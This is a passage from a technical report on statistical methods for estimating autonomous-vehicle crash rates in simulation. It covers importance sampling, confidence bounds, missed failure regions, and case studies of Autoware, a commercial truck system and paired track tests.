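The interval is far too narrow. An ordinary scenario has a weight of about 10, so a single failure among the 1,000 ordinary tests would have raised the estimate from 0.00001 to 0.001. No such failure occurred, but 1,000 clean tests are weak evidence that none will. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each group gives the following upper bounds:

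| Scenario group | Upper bound on failure rate in the group | Share of driving | Contribution to overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37% | 99.9% | 0.0037 |
| Hard | 1.23% | 0.1% | 0.000012 |

The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as roughly 0.0037, about 370 times the estimate. Nearly all of that 0.0037 comes from the group in which the vehicle never failed.

The usual interval doesn't account for this because it is based on the spread of the weighted results in the sample, and the ordinary tests, which all scored zero, add almost nothing to that spread. If the vehicle fails in one of every 2,000 ordinary scenarios, the overall failure rate would be about 50 times the estimate, but the vehicle would still have a 61% chance of passing all 1,000 ordinary tests and producing the same interval.

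Analysts often report an effective sample size alongside a weighted estimate:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted scenarios that would give the same precision. In the toy domain it is about 1,000 out of 10,000, because the ordinary tests carry 99.9% of the total weight. Owen cautions that the formula treats the weights as unrelated to the results, and here they are closely related. The figure understates the precision for hard failures, which 9,000 tests measured to within about 10%. It is a fair guide to how well the test set can rule out failures elsewhere, since 1,000 scenarios drawn from P with no failures would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate.

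A concentration inequality, such as Hoeffding's, is an alternative to the usual interval that holds for any number of tests. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance sampling estimator with this kind of guarantee. The bound can be loose, because a general inequality must allow for the largest possible weight. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the toy domain multiplies the earlier margin of 0.012 by 10 and gives a ceiling of about 12%. Bounding each group separately gives a much tighter result.

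The developer would need about 370,000 ordinary tests without a failure to reduce the ordinary group's contribution to 0.00001. Under the rule of three, a bound of that size requires 300,000 failure-free scenarios drawn from P. Importance sampling saves many tests when failures occur where the testers expect them, but it does not reduce the number needed to show that common scenarios are free of failures.

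### Errors in the operational distribution

The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the P in its weights. If hard scenarios make up 1% of driving instead of 0.1%, the same 90 failures give a rate of 0.0001, ten times higher. The standard error also rises tenfold, so the relative standard error is still 10%, and the analyst can't detect the mistake from the test results.

Suppose the analyst estimated the share of hard scenarios from 5,000 recorded scenarios, 5 of which were hard. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 0.03% to 0.23%. The estimated failure rate could then lie between 0.000003 and 0.000023, even ignoring sampling error in the tests. The analyst would need more recordings, rather than more simulations, to narrow this range.

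Scenarios with many variables make the problem harder. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues trained neural networks on recorded highway traffic to imitate human drivers, then used a distribution over these networks as part of P. They state that the resulting probability has meaning only insofar as this distribution can be estimated. They expect the search for dangerous scenarios to work even when an inaccurate P makes the rate wrong.

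An analyst can at least find out how much the estimated failure rate depends on P by recalculating the weights for several distributions. Owen describes this method, which reuses one set of results and so needs no new runs. A developer could report the failure rate for every share of hard scenarios that is plausible given the recordings. The method becomes unreliable when the new distribution is far from the one that supplied the tests, because a few results then have most of the weight.

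### Weights that multiply over time

In many simulators, the other road users choose a new action at every time step. *Flow to Rare Events* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2024) writes a scenario's probability as the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each later action, given the traffic at that moment. The importance weight is then also a product, with one ratio for the starting state and one for each step.

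Products of many ratios are unstable. Suppose that in each of 100 steps, the car ahead brakes hard with a probability of 1% on the road and 10% in the test. Each step with hard braking multiplies the weight by 0.1, and each step without it multiplies the weight by 1.1. A typical test run contains ten hard brakings and has a weight of about 0.0000005, while a run with none has a weight of about 13,800. Runs without hard braking make up 37% of real driving, but a set of 10,000 test runs has about a 77% chance of containing no such run.

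The average squared weight in this example is 1.09 per step, or 1.09¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5,500 over a 100-step run. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that importance sampling is reliably accurate only if the number of runs is much larger than this full-run average. Dividing the 10,000 runs by 5,500 gives an effective sample size of about 2.

Suppose further that the vehicle fails only if the car ahead brakes hard in two particular steps, which happens once in 10,000 scenarios. With more frequent braking in only those two steps, the estimate needs about a hundredth as many runs as plain sampling from P. Making braking more frequent in all 100 steps instead takes about 47 times as many runs as plain sampling, because the other 98 steps only add random variation to the weights.

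Owen estimates the probability that a project of ten tasks with random lengths, which takes about 18 days on average, will take more than 70. Making every task four times longer on average produces many runs longer than 70 days, but one run in a sample of 10,000 carries 43% of the weight, and the effective sample size is only 4.9. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date works much better. With 200,000 runs, it gives a probability of 0.000032 with a standard error of about 1% of that value, and the variance is roughly 1,200 times smaller than with plain sampling.

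The critical variables are harder to pick out in traffic. The highway test by O'Kelly and colleagues has about 500 variables, 404 of which are weights in the neural network that drives the other cars. To keep the calculation stable, they let the average of each weight move by at most 0.01. This restriction also keeps the test distribution close to P, which limits how many dangerous events it can produce. Their method found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

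### Searching for a good test distribution

Adaptive methods use early simulations to find out where the failures are. The cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues use, starts from P and improves the test distribution in rounds:

1. The tester simulates a batch of scenarios and ranks them by danger, for example by the shortest time to collision.
2. The most dangerous 1%, say, become the target for that round, even if none of them is a failure.
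3. An optimiser adjusts the test distribution to make scenarios like these more likely. It weights each one by P/Q so that common dangers count for more than very unlikely ones.
4. The tester repeats the cycle with the new distribution, and the danger threshold rises until it reaches the definition of failure.
5. The tester fixes the final distribution, draws a new sample from it and calculates the weighted failure rate.

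The threshold starts low and rises because the first batch may contain no failures to learn from. The last step matters because its draws are independent and come from a known distribution, unlike those of a fuzzer that searches for failures and counts them at the same time. In the highway test, the method learned to generate traffic that boxed the vehicle in, with the cars behind it driving about 20% faster.

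The search itself requires simulations. While tuning the method on a simple driving policy that doesn't use camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues ran 100 search rounds of 5,000 simulations each, then 100,000 more simulations for the estimate. For the rarest event they report, the same total of 600,000 plain simulations would have given a smaller standard error. The method compares better with plain simulation in their main experiment, on a policy that uses camera images, where the search took only 20 rounds of 1,000.

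Splitting, also known as subset simulation, avoids importance weights. It breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, such as coming within 2 seconds of a collision, then within 1 second given that the vehicle has come within 2, and so on. The failure rate is the product of these conditional probabilities. Eight steps with a probability of 10% each give a rate of one in 100 million. If the tester could draw 1,000 independent scenarios at each step, 8,000 runs would estimate that rate with a relative standard error of about 27%.

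In practice, the tester cannot sample directly from the scenarios that exceed a danger threshold. The usual solution is to make small random changes to scenarios already found above the threshold and keep the variants that still exceed it. These variants resemble the originals, so they provide less information than independent samples. If a step starts with only one kind of dangerous scenario, it may also never find another kind.

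### How a test can miss a whole failure region

In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove that an unbiased estimate can be far too low and still look precise. Their example has one normally distributed variable and two separate failure regions, and the test distribution is centred on one of those regions.

Suppose a vehicle is merging in front of another car, and the only variable is that car's speed. The vehicle crashes if the other car is at least 4 standard deviations faster than average, or at least 3 standard deviations slower. Fast cars cause 3.2 crashes per 100,000 merges and slow ones cause 135, so the true rate is about 138 per 100,000. The testers know about the fast cars and centre the test distribution on them.

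A test of 10,000 runs will almost certainly give an estimate of about 3.2 crashes per 100,000, with an estimated standard error of about 2%. The true rate is more than 40 times higher. A slow-car crash would occur about once in 800 billion test runs and would have a weight of around a billion. The estimator is unbiased only because this huge, practically unobservable result offsets all the low ones.

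More elaborate checks on the sample do not solve the problem. A common practice is to run simulations until the estimated variance is small enough. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that this rule is likely to stop the simulations at or before a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, regardless of P, Q and the quantity of interest.

Adaptive methods can also miss a failure region and underestimate the failure rate. Owen applies the cross-entropy method to a problem with two equally likely failure regions. The test distribution moves towards one of them, and the estimate is about half the true value. In an artificial two-variable problem, Arief and colleagues found that a simple version of the method also gave estimates about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy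 method that could place tests around two centres did well, but a tester has to know how many centres to allow. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with three failure regions in which adaptive methods easily miss the third.

Some driving results are consistent with this kind of error, though they don't prove it. At one of the four danger thresholds O'Kelly and colleagues tested, their weighted estimate of the rate was 0.00108, while 1.3 million plain simulations gave 0.00133, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Few studies have a long plain run to compare with, because the method is meant to avoid needing one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises works that report failure rates or weighted scores without any statistical evidence that the results reflect the real world.

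A tester can partly guard against missed regions by drawing a fixed share of scenarios from P itself, which Owen calls a defensive mixture. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. In the merging example, 1,000 of the 10,000 runs would then come from P, and the tester would have a 74% chance of seeing at least one slow-car crash. Each such crash would add about 100 per 100,000 to the estimate and raise the standard error sharply enough for the tester to notice the problem. The protection is only partial because the draws from P can also miss the region. The toy domain's test set is almost exactly a mixture of this kind, with 10% of its tests in ordinary scenarios.

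### An upper bound from the edge of the failure region

Arief and colleagues propose avoiding underestimates of the failure rate by estimating the probability of a larger set of scenarios that is certain to contain every failure. This requires an assumption about the shape of the failure region, which they call orthogonal monotonicity. Once the tester has arranged every variable so that higher values are more dangerous, any scenario whose values are all at least as high as those of a failing scenario must also fail.

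Suppose a vehicle that passes a scenario also passes every scenario that is no more extreme in any variable. Say the only variables are how fast the vehicle is closing on the car ahead and how hard that car brakes. Each exceeds a certain high value in one encounter out of 10,000. If the vehicle passes a single test with both variables at those values, it can fail only in encounters where at least one of them is higher. These make up at most 2 in 10,000 encounters, so the failure rate is at most 0.0002. Without the assumption, the rule of three would require 15,000 random tests without a failure to give the same bound.

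The full method, certifiable deep importance sampling, has two stages. In the first, the tester simulates scenarios chosen by any search method and records which ones the vehicle passes. Each pass rules out failure in a box that stretches from the mildest possible scenario to the one tested. The region outside the boxes, where the vehicle might fail, is called the outer approximation. If the assumption holds, the outer approximation contains the whole failure region, including parts the search never visited.

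The boxes have a jagged outline that makes the next stage slow, so a neural network learns a smoother boundary. The method then adjusts the network's threshold until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. An inaccurate network makes the approximation larger than necessary, but it cannot make the bound too low.

The second stage estimates how often scenarios drawn from P would fall within the outer approximation. An optimiser finds its dominating points, which are the most likely scenarios in different parts of the region, and importance sampling then draws scenarios around all of them. The network describes the whole region explicitly, so the optimiser can search it systematically and there is no longer a danger of missing a region. This stage needs no further simulations of the vehicle, since the network classifies each scenario as inside or outside the approximation.

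The outer approximation contains every failure, so its probability is at least the failure rate θ. The estimate of this probability is therefore an upper bound on θ, apart from sampling error that the tester can make small with enough draws. In a test on a ten-step random walk, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

Arief and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated vehicle following a human-driven car for 60 seconds. The car ahead changes its acceleration every 4 seconds, which gives 15 variables, and a collision counts as a failure. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Their method needed 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the jagged boxes alone. Its upper bounds were higher than the estimates from simple cross-entropy and splitting, but they could not confirm that the bounds were correct because the true crash rate was unknown.

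Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) report in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that the bound quickly becomes too cautious as the number of variables grows, mainly because the first stage can no longer explore enough of the boundary. Their less cautious version relies on the network's boundary being approximately right, so it loses the guarantee against underestimates.

### Whether a complete driving system fits the assumption

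The Intelligent Driver Model controls the vehicle in the car-following test. It is a formula that sets acceleration from the vehicle's speed, its distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. The simulated vehicle has no cameras and never misidentifies an object. Arief and colleagues checked the monotonicity assumption by plotting crashes for pairs of the first five variables, holding the rest constant, and the plots looked monotone.

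Even so, they describe this test as only close to monotone. A car that brakes early also slows the vehicle behind it, which can make a later hard stop less dangerous. A scenario with more braking at every step could therefore end safely while a milder one ends in a crash. They acknowledge that the method guarantees nothing for tasks that break the monotonicity assumption, and suggest that a neural network might learn to re-describe such tasks in variables that satisfy it.

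With a complete system, there are more reasons to doubt that failures become more likely as conditions become more extreme. The software may not respond to moderate braking ahead but make an emergency stop when the braking is hard, which makes the moderate scenario more dangerous. The conditions that cause perception errors also often have no natural order of severity. A low sun may hide a traffic light at one angle but not at angles on either side of it, so we couldn't order the angles from mild to extreme without already knowing which ones cause failures.

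*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system instead of a simple formula. Its two search methods found rare failures where plain sampling found none. The failures fell into several distinct groups, and the study traced them to specific flaws in the perception system. Failures caused by perception flaws don't necessarily become more likely as traffic becomes more dangerous, so they could violate monotonicity, although the existence of separate groups doesn't by itself contradict it.

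A single pair of scenarios can disprove the assumption, if the vehicle fails the milder one and passes the more extreme one. Random test data rarely contains pairs that can be compared this way, because with 15 independent variables, only about one pair in 16,000 has one scenario that is more extreme in every variable. Testers would do better to create the pairs by taking scenarios that the vehicle passed, making them milder and rerunning them. A long series of consistent pairs would make the assumption more plausible without proving it.

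The assumption is easiest to defend for a narrow task, such as braking for a car that the software has already detected correctly. In that example, the bound covers only crashes that happen despite correct detection, so the developer would need separate evidence on how often detection fails.

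## Crash rates estimated in simulation

Since 2016, researchers have used importance sampling to estimate failure rates for everything from simple driving models to complete driving systems. The accuracy of each estimate depends on how well the simulated traffic represents the operational distribution P.

### Experiments from 2016 to 2023

The 2016 work on lane changes, the highway test by O'Kelly and colleagues, and the openpilot study, all mentioned earlier, are three of the five main early experiments. The other two introduced the method that the University of Michigan later used. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues let simulated traffic behave normally most of the time and made one nearby vehicle dangerous at selected moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation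 of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the dangerous vehicles by trial and error, using only the safety-critical moments of each run.

| Study | System tested | Source of P | Failure counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes (2016) | Model of a car with cruise control and emergency braking | Lane changes recorded in Michigan | Conflict, crash or injury | 2,000 to 20,000 times less driving than plain sampling |
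| O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) | Driving policy that uses camera images | Recorded highway traffic | Time to collision below a threshold | 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling |
| openpilot (2019) | Commercial driver-assistance software | Model of ordinary traffic | Coming within 0.1 seconds of a collision | About 1 failure in 10,000 runs |
| Feng and colleagues (2021) | Driving models on a simulated highway | Recorded human driving | Crash | Several orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling |
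| Feng and colleagues (2023) | Real automated car on test tracks, among simulated vehicles | Recorded human driving | Crash | 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than plain sampling |

The methods can't be ranked by their speed-ups, because the speed-up depends partly on how rare the target failure is. Plain sampling needs more runs to estimate a rarer failure, so a method with a rarer target looks faster. The number of variables also matters. The 2016 work described each lane change with a handful of variables, while O'Kelly and colleagues used about 500.

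A speed-up is also not evidence of accuracy on the road, because it compares two ways of sampling the same simulated traffic. Even within one simulator, the faster method can give a different result from the slower one, as it did at one of the danger thresholds in the highway test.

### How the Michigan team built its traffic

In October 2026, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted a two-part study of Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes the method and *Part II* the results. The software drives laps of a simulated copy of the Mcity test facility, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The operational design domain is city driving at up to 30 miles per hour, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather.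 The study defines a failure as a collision.

The simulated traffic around the vehicle is meant to reproduce P and is called a naturalistic driving environment. In the first version of the study, from May 2025, the Intelligent Driver Model controls how simulated drivers follow one another, with settings fitted to recordings from Waymo and from an older study of 100 instrumented cars. A second standard model, with its default settings, controls lane changes.

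Both models describe driving without crashes, so Liu and colleagues add human error. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a certain time. Drivers can also overlook traffic lights and signs. These lapses produce dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and conflicts at roundabouts.

The next step is to decide how often the lapses occur. Each kind of lapse, i, starts with a base probability. Liu and colleagues estimate how much it contributes to each type of crash, k, and write this contribution as A_ki. They then multiply the base probability by an adjustable factor, I_i. If crashes rise in proportion to lapses, the simulated rate of crash type k is:

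R̂_k = Σ A_ki · I_i

An optimiser chooses the factors, each between 0.5 and 2, that minimise the total difference between the simulated and recorded rates. The proportional relationship holds only for small changes, so the team reruns the simulation with the new probabilities and repeats the calculation until the crash pattern settles.

In an invented example with two kinds of lapse, the first simulation produces 0.8 side-on crashes per million miles from missed traffic lights, and 0.2 side-on and 1.5 rear-end crashes from missed vehicles. The recorded rates are 1.4 side-on and 1.2 rear-end crashes. The optimiser multiplies the probability of missing a vehicle by 0.8, which lowers rear-end crashes to 1.2 and side-on crashes from missed vehicles to 0.16. Missed lights must then account for the remaining 1.24 side-on crashes, so the optimiser multiplies the probability of missing a light by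 1.55.

### Why the match with crash statistics is weak confirmation

After this adjustment, the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. Liu and colleagues take the match as confirmation that their environment is faithful. In the first version, however, they say they used Michigan crash data from the same years to set the lapse probabilities so that the crash rate, crash types and crash locations would agree.

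| Feature of the traffic | Data used for fitting | Data used for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Overall crash rate | Michigan crash data, 2016–2021 | Michigan crash data, 2016–2021 |
| Crash types and locations | Michigan crash data, 2016–2021 | Ann Arbor crashes from the same state database |
| Traffic density, speeds and waits at lights | Driving recordings for the car-following model | No real data for comparison |

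The 2% difference therefore shows that the optimiser worked. It is little independent evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic, because a poor model of human driving could match the total if it had enough adjustable probabilities. Fitting the lapses to some years or cities and predicting the crashes in others would be a stronger check.

Simulators with the same, correct crash rate can differ in how dangerous their traffic is for an autonomous vehicle. Suppose one simulator has 30 short lapses per million miles, and one in ten ends in a crash between human drivers. Another has 3 long lapses per million miles, and all of them end in a crash. Both produce 3 crashes per million miles. A vehicle that reacts too slowly to avoid any of these lapses would crash 30 times per million miles in the first simulator and 3 times in the second. Data on near-misses between human drivers could help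 distinguish the two, since 27 of the 30 short lapses end without a crash.

The target of 3.00 comes from crash data that omit minor collisions drivers did not report, whereas a simulator can record every contact. Fitting all simulated contacts to this target would make human lapses too rare in the simulation. The data also come from Michigan as a whole, but the simulated domain excludes night driving, bad weather and fast roads. If the target covers all of the state's driving, the human crash rate in the simulated domain could be higher or lower than 3.00.

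### The estimate of 0.00301 crashes per mile

Human crashes are too rare for plain sampling to be practical, so Liu and colleagues test Autoware in an altered version of the traffic, which they call the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. It follows the method of Feng, Yan and colleagues. At each time step, the simulator considers every action u that each nearby vehicle might take in the current situation s, and calculates how critical the action is:

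V = P(u | s) · P(crash | s, u)

The first factor is how likely a human driver is to take the action. The second is how likely the action is to cause a crash, which comes from a model of human driving that stands in for Autoware. The simulator adds up V for each vehicle, selects the vehicle with the highest total, and makes its dangerous actions more likely. The other vehicles behave normally.

In the first version of the study, the simulator multiplies the probability of a dangerous action by 3,000, up to a maximum of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. If a human driver runs a red light in one of 100,000 opportunities, the simulated driver does so in 3% of them, and a resulting crash counts as 1/3,000 of a crash. At a roundabout, the cap would limit an equally rare mistake to 1%, and a resulting crash would count as 1/1,000. When no vehicle poses a danger, the simulator leaves the probabilities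 unchanged (Q equals P), so the importance weight doesn't change either. This avoids much of the random variation that comes from altering traffic at every step.

Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps over roughly 936 hours on several cloud servers. They estimated that Autoware crashes 0.00301 times per mile, or once every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash 3.00 times per million miles, or once every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's estimated rate is about 1,000 times higher.

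The text gives no confidence interval for the estimate and no measured speed-up for this vehicle. A rough calculation suggests that plain sampling would also have worked. If each lap were a mile long, 3,500 ordinary laps at this rate would contain about 10 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 30%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 33,000 miles, or 33 million miles for a vehicle as safe as the human drivers. The Autoware test therefore does not show how well the method works when crashes are as rare as they are for human drivers.

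There is also reason to expect large weights in the Autoware results, because the human stand-in predicts which actions would endanger a human driver, and Autoware can crash in situations that a person would handle easily. If Autoware hits a vehicle that is behaving normally, the crash may count as a whole crash instead of 1/3,000 of one. Over 3,500 one-mile laps, one such crash would add 0.00029 crashes per mile, about a tenth of the estimate.

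Two choices make the estimate too low as a measure of all failures. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the true positions of all other road users, so the rate includes no crashes caused by misreading camera or lidar data. They also excluded laps in which the vehicle got stuck, according to the first version of their paper. They found that Autoware sometimes stopped in a small roundabout and could not continue after another vehicle edged in, a fault the developers fixed. On a real road, a car stranded in a roundabout might be hit from behind.

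The comparison with human drivers also depends on how crashes are counted. If the Michigan rate divides crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles, a collision between two cars counts once, although two drivers experienced it. The Autoware rate counts every crash that one vehicle experiences. If every human crash involved two cars, each driver would have 6 crashes per million miles, and the ratio would be about 500 instead of 1,000. The Autoware crashes also include some in which another driver was at fault. For example, when the software had the right of way at a roundabout, it reacted to entering vehicles only once they were in its path.

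None of these corrections would make Autoware's crash rate comparable to a human driver's. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the true rate would still be 100 times the Michigan figure. But if a commercial vehicle's estimated rate were 20% below the human rate, any of the same problems could reverse the conclusion that it crashes less often than a human driver.

### What a pass in a competency test proves

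The Michigan study also includes a Behavioral Competency Test, which works more like a driving examination. It has 14 parts, such as responding to a car that cuts in or making a left turn across traffic. Each part consists of 33 to 99 cases. The vehicle drives each case three times and fails the part if it collides even once. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 parts.

In the cut-in part, a case is a combination of the gap to the other car and the difference in speed. Liu and colleagues grade its risk by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. They exclude cases that need almost no braking and those that no vehicle could survive. Autoware completed all 36 remaining cases without a collision. If they were independent random draws, the 95% upper confidence bound would be:

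1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 8%

Counting all 108 runs separately would lower the bound to 2.7%, but it would treat repeats of the same case as new cases. In the part where another car turns left across Autoware's path, 55 of the 99 cases ended in a collision on all three runs and the other 44 on none, so the repeats there added no information about other cases.

The team spread the cases across levels of risk, with more at high risk, instead of drawing them at random. The 8% bound therefore applies only if the 36 results are as informative as random draws from a distribution with that mix of risks.

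Suppose that cut-ins with this mix of risks occur once every 1,000 miles. A failure probability of 8% would then mean 80 crashes per million miles, about 27 times the Michigan rate for all crashes combined. The vehicle would have to pass about 1,000 independent cases without a collision to show that cut-ins alone cause no more than 3 crashes per million miles.

Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one test case will probably pass similar ones, which lets them conclude more from each pass. Each passed case covers a neighbourhood of gaps and speeds, which is smaller for riskier cases. Confidence in the vehicle depends on the probability that these neighbourhoods contain an undetected failure. In the cut-in example, however, they set the probability of no undetected failure to 1, so the certificate depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will pass every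 case in its neighbourhood.

Results from the failed parts of the test give reasons to doubt this. In one case, where a car turned right in front of Autoware, passing once did not guarantee passing again. The software braked and avoided a collision in two runs but did not brake at all in the third. The time to collision at the start was 1.25 seconds in the failed run and 1.26 to 1.28 seconds in the others.

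The risk grades were also poor predictors of Autoware's failures. When a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, 21 of the 27 low-risk runs ended in a collision, but 12 of the 45 high-risk runs did not, because the car had passed before the pedestrian reached its path. These mismatches occurred even though Autoware had perfect information about the pedestrian's position. Results like these make the monotonicity assumption of Arief and colleagues hard to defend for a complete system.

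A system can also pass a test despite driving weakly. In the cut-in runs, Autoware's average braking was always between 1.65 and 2.07 metres per second squared, however much the situation required. Only two runs required more than 2, and in one of them, which required 4.88, Autoware avoided the other car without braking that hard. More cut-ins that require hard braking might well produce collisions. Autoware also passed the part in which a car in the next lane drifts towards it, although Autoware's front drew level with the other car's rear in 31 of the 108 runs.

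The results of the test changed considerably between the two versions of the study, although Autoware passed six parts each time.

| Part of the test | Cases with a collision, May 2025 | Cases with a collision, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0 of 36 |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0 of 36 |
| Car turns right in front | 39 of 72 | 3 of 72 |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 5 of 91 |
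| Autoware enters a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 26 of 33 |

A different set of cases or a different version of Autoware could explain some of these changes. The estimate of 0.00301, the number of laps and the hours of computing did not change, so the estimate probably comes from the earlier simulations and may not describe the software that passed the cut-in test in October 2026. A developer who publishes a crash rate alongside a competency result should state which software version produced each.

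### What the track tests added

The Michigan team also tested two real cars at Mcity. The first was a Tesla Model 3 using its own cameras and version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. In one situation, a dummy car turned left across its path. In the other, a dummy child moved into the road away from a crosswalk. Low robotic platforms carried the dummies so that a collision would do no damage. The Tesla passed all five cases in each situation.

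These tests showed that an outside team can examine a commercial car without access to its software, but there were too few of them to measure its reliability. Five passes in a row give an upper confidence bound of 45% on the failure rate, again only if the cases are independent draws. Liu and colleagues did not report simulating the same Tesla in the same cases, so the results cannot show whether their simulator predicts real behaviour.

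The other car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, drove the laps on the real track among virtual vehicles. The test included real steering, braking and tyre grip, but the team again bypassed the perception software and supplied the true positions of other vehicles. Because the traffic was simulated, the experiment could not check whether real drivers make the simulated drivers' mistakes at the simulated rates.

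The Lincoln crashed in several ways over multiple laps, and Liu and colleagues describe these crashes as consistent with the simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked too late to avoid it. Liu and colleagues do not give the number of laps, the number of crashes or a crash rate for these tests, so the agreement covers only the kinds of crash and cannot confirm the figure of 0.00301.

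### Finding failures without estimating their probability

The Michigan team used its adversarial traffic both to find crashes and to calculate a crash rate. A search can find crashes without calculating a rate, as the July 2026 study of a commercial self-driving truck system shows. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues, from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, simulated a car cutting in front of a truck on a highway. They added errors to the car's position as the truck's software perceived it, and counted a collision between the two vehicles as a failure.

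The errors follow an assumed distribution with an average of zero. The typical error along the road grows with distance, from 1 metre at close range to 2 metres when the car is 50 metres away. The typical sideways error is about 0.2 metres.

In 2,000 plain runs with errors drawn from this distribution, the truck never hit the car. A simple driving formula, by contrast, crashed in 40.1% of its plain runs. The team then used two search methods to choose the errors, with 300 evaluation runs each:

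| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average log-probability of the errors before a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing trains software by trial and error to choose position errors that cause a collision, and rewards it for choosing likely ones. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the position errors from the runs that came closest to the other car, then uses it to produce similar errors.

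The percentages measure how successful each search was at finding collisions, not how often the truck would crash. Adaptive stress testing produced about 30 times as many collisions per run as the diffusion method, but its collisions involved patterns of error similar to one another and were far less probable on average.

The collisions can still help engineers. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the nine collisions found by the diffusion method to the truck's planning software. In the other four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The patterns they extracted from failures found by adaptive stress testing caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so the developer can reproduce these failures and work on repairing them.

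Only the 2,000 plain runs, which produced no collisions, put a bound on the collision probability. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound is about 0.15% for this cut-in under the assumed errors. To calculate a probability from the search results, the team would need the importance weight of each collision and a search that reaches every important kind of failure.

Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution of sensor errors instead of measuring those of a real sensor. They treat this distribution as a limit that a sensor must meet, and argue that a truck whose sensor meets it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That argument works for the size of each error but not necessarily for how long the errors last. They found that a collision required a consistent error to the left. If successive errors are independent and average zero, the chance that 20 in a row will point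 left is about one in a million. A slightly misaligned sensor could err to the left 20 times in a row on every trip, even if each error were no larger than 0.2 metres. To estimate a crash probability, a developer would therefore have to measure how long position errors persist in real sensors, as well as how large they are.

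## Experiments that repeat simulated scenarios in reality

Testers can measure the reality gap by running a scenario in simulation, staging the same scenario on a track or road, and checking whether the two verdicts agree. A scenario that goes through both steps is a paired test.

### False alarms and false passes

Each paired test has one of four outcomes:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
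|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | Confirmed failure | False alarm |
| Passes in simulation | False pass | Confirmed pass |

The two kinds of disagreement have very different effects on a safety bound. Let s be the simulated failure rate under the operational distribution P, r the share of simulated failures that recur in reality, and m the false-pass rate, meaning the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. The real failure rate is:

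θ = s · r + (1 − s) · m

False alarms lower r. An analyst with no data on them can assume that every simulated failure is real (r = 1), which at worst makes the bound too high. There is no useful cautious assumption for false passes, because setting m to 1 gives a bound of 100%, and setting it to 0 assumes that the simulator never misses a failure.

False passes also matter more as the vehicle improves. If it fails in one of 100,000 simulated scenarios and the false-pass rate is one in 1,000, the real failure rate is about one in 1,000, a hundred times the simulated rate, whether or not any of the simulated failures recur in reality.

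### What 30 clean repeats prove

Suppose a developer picks 30 scenarios at random from those the vehicle passed in simulation, repeats them on a track and sees no failures. The zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate of:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Even if the vehicle had passed ten million simulated scenarios in a row, these repeats alone would be compatible with a real-world failure rate of 9.5%. The true rate may be far lower, but the developer needs other evidence to claim that. An upper bound of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 repeats without a failure.

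If the vehicle passes practically every simulated scenario, a random sample of simulated passes is practically a random sample from P, so the same 30,000 physical tests would give the same bound without a simulator. To get more information from each physical test, an estimator has to use the correlation between simulated and real results as well as the number of false passes.

### A full-size car on a closed track

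In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated scenarios with a real Lincoln MKZ. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The simulator, LGSVL, contained a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California.

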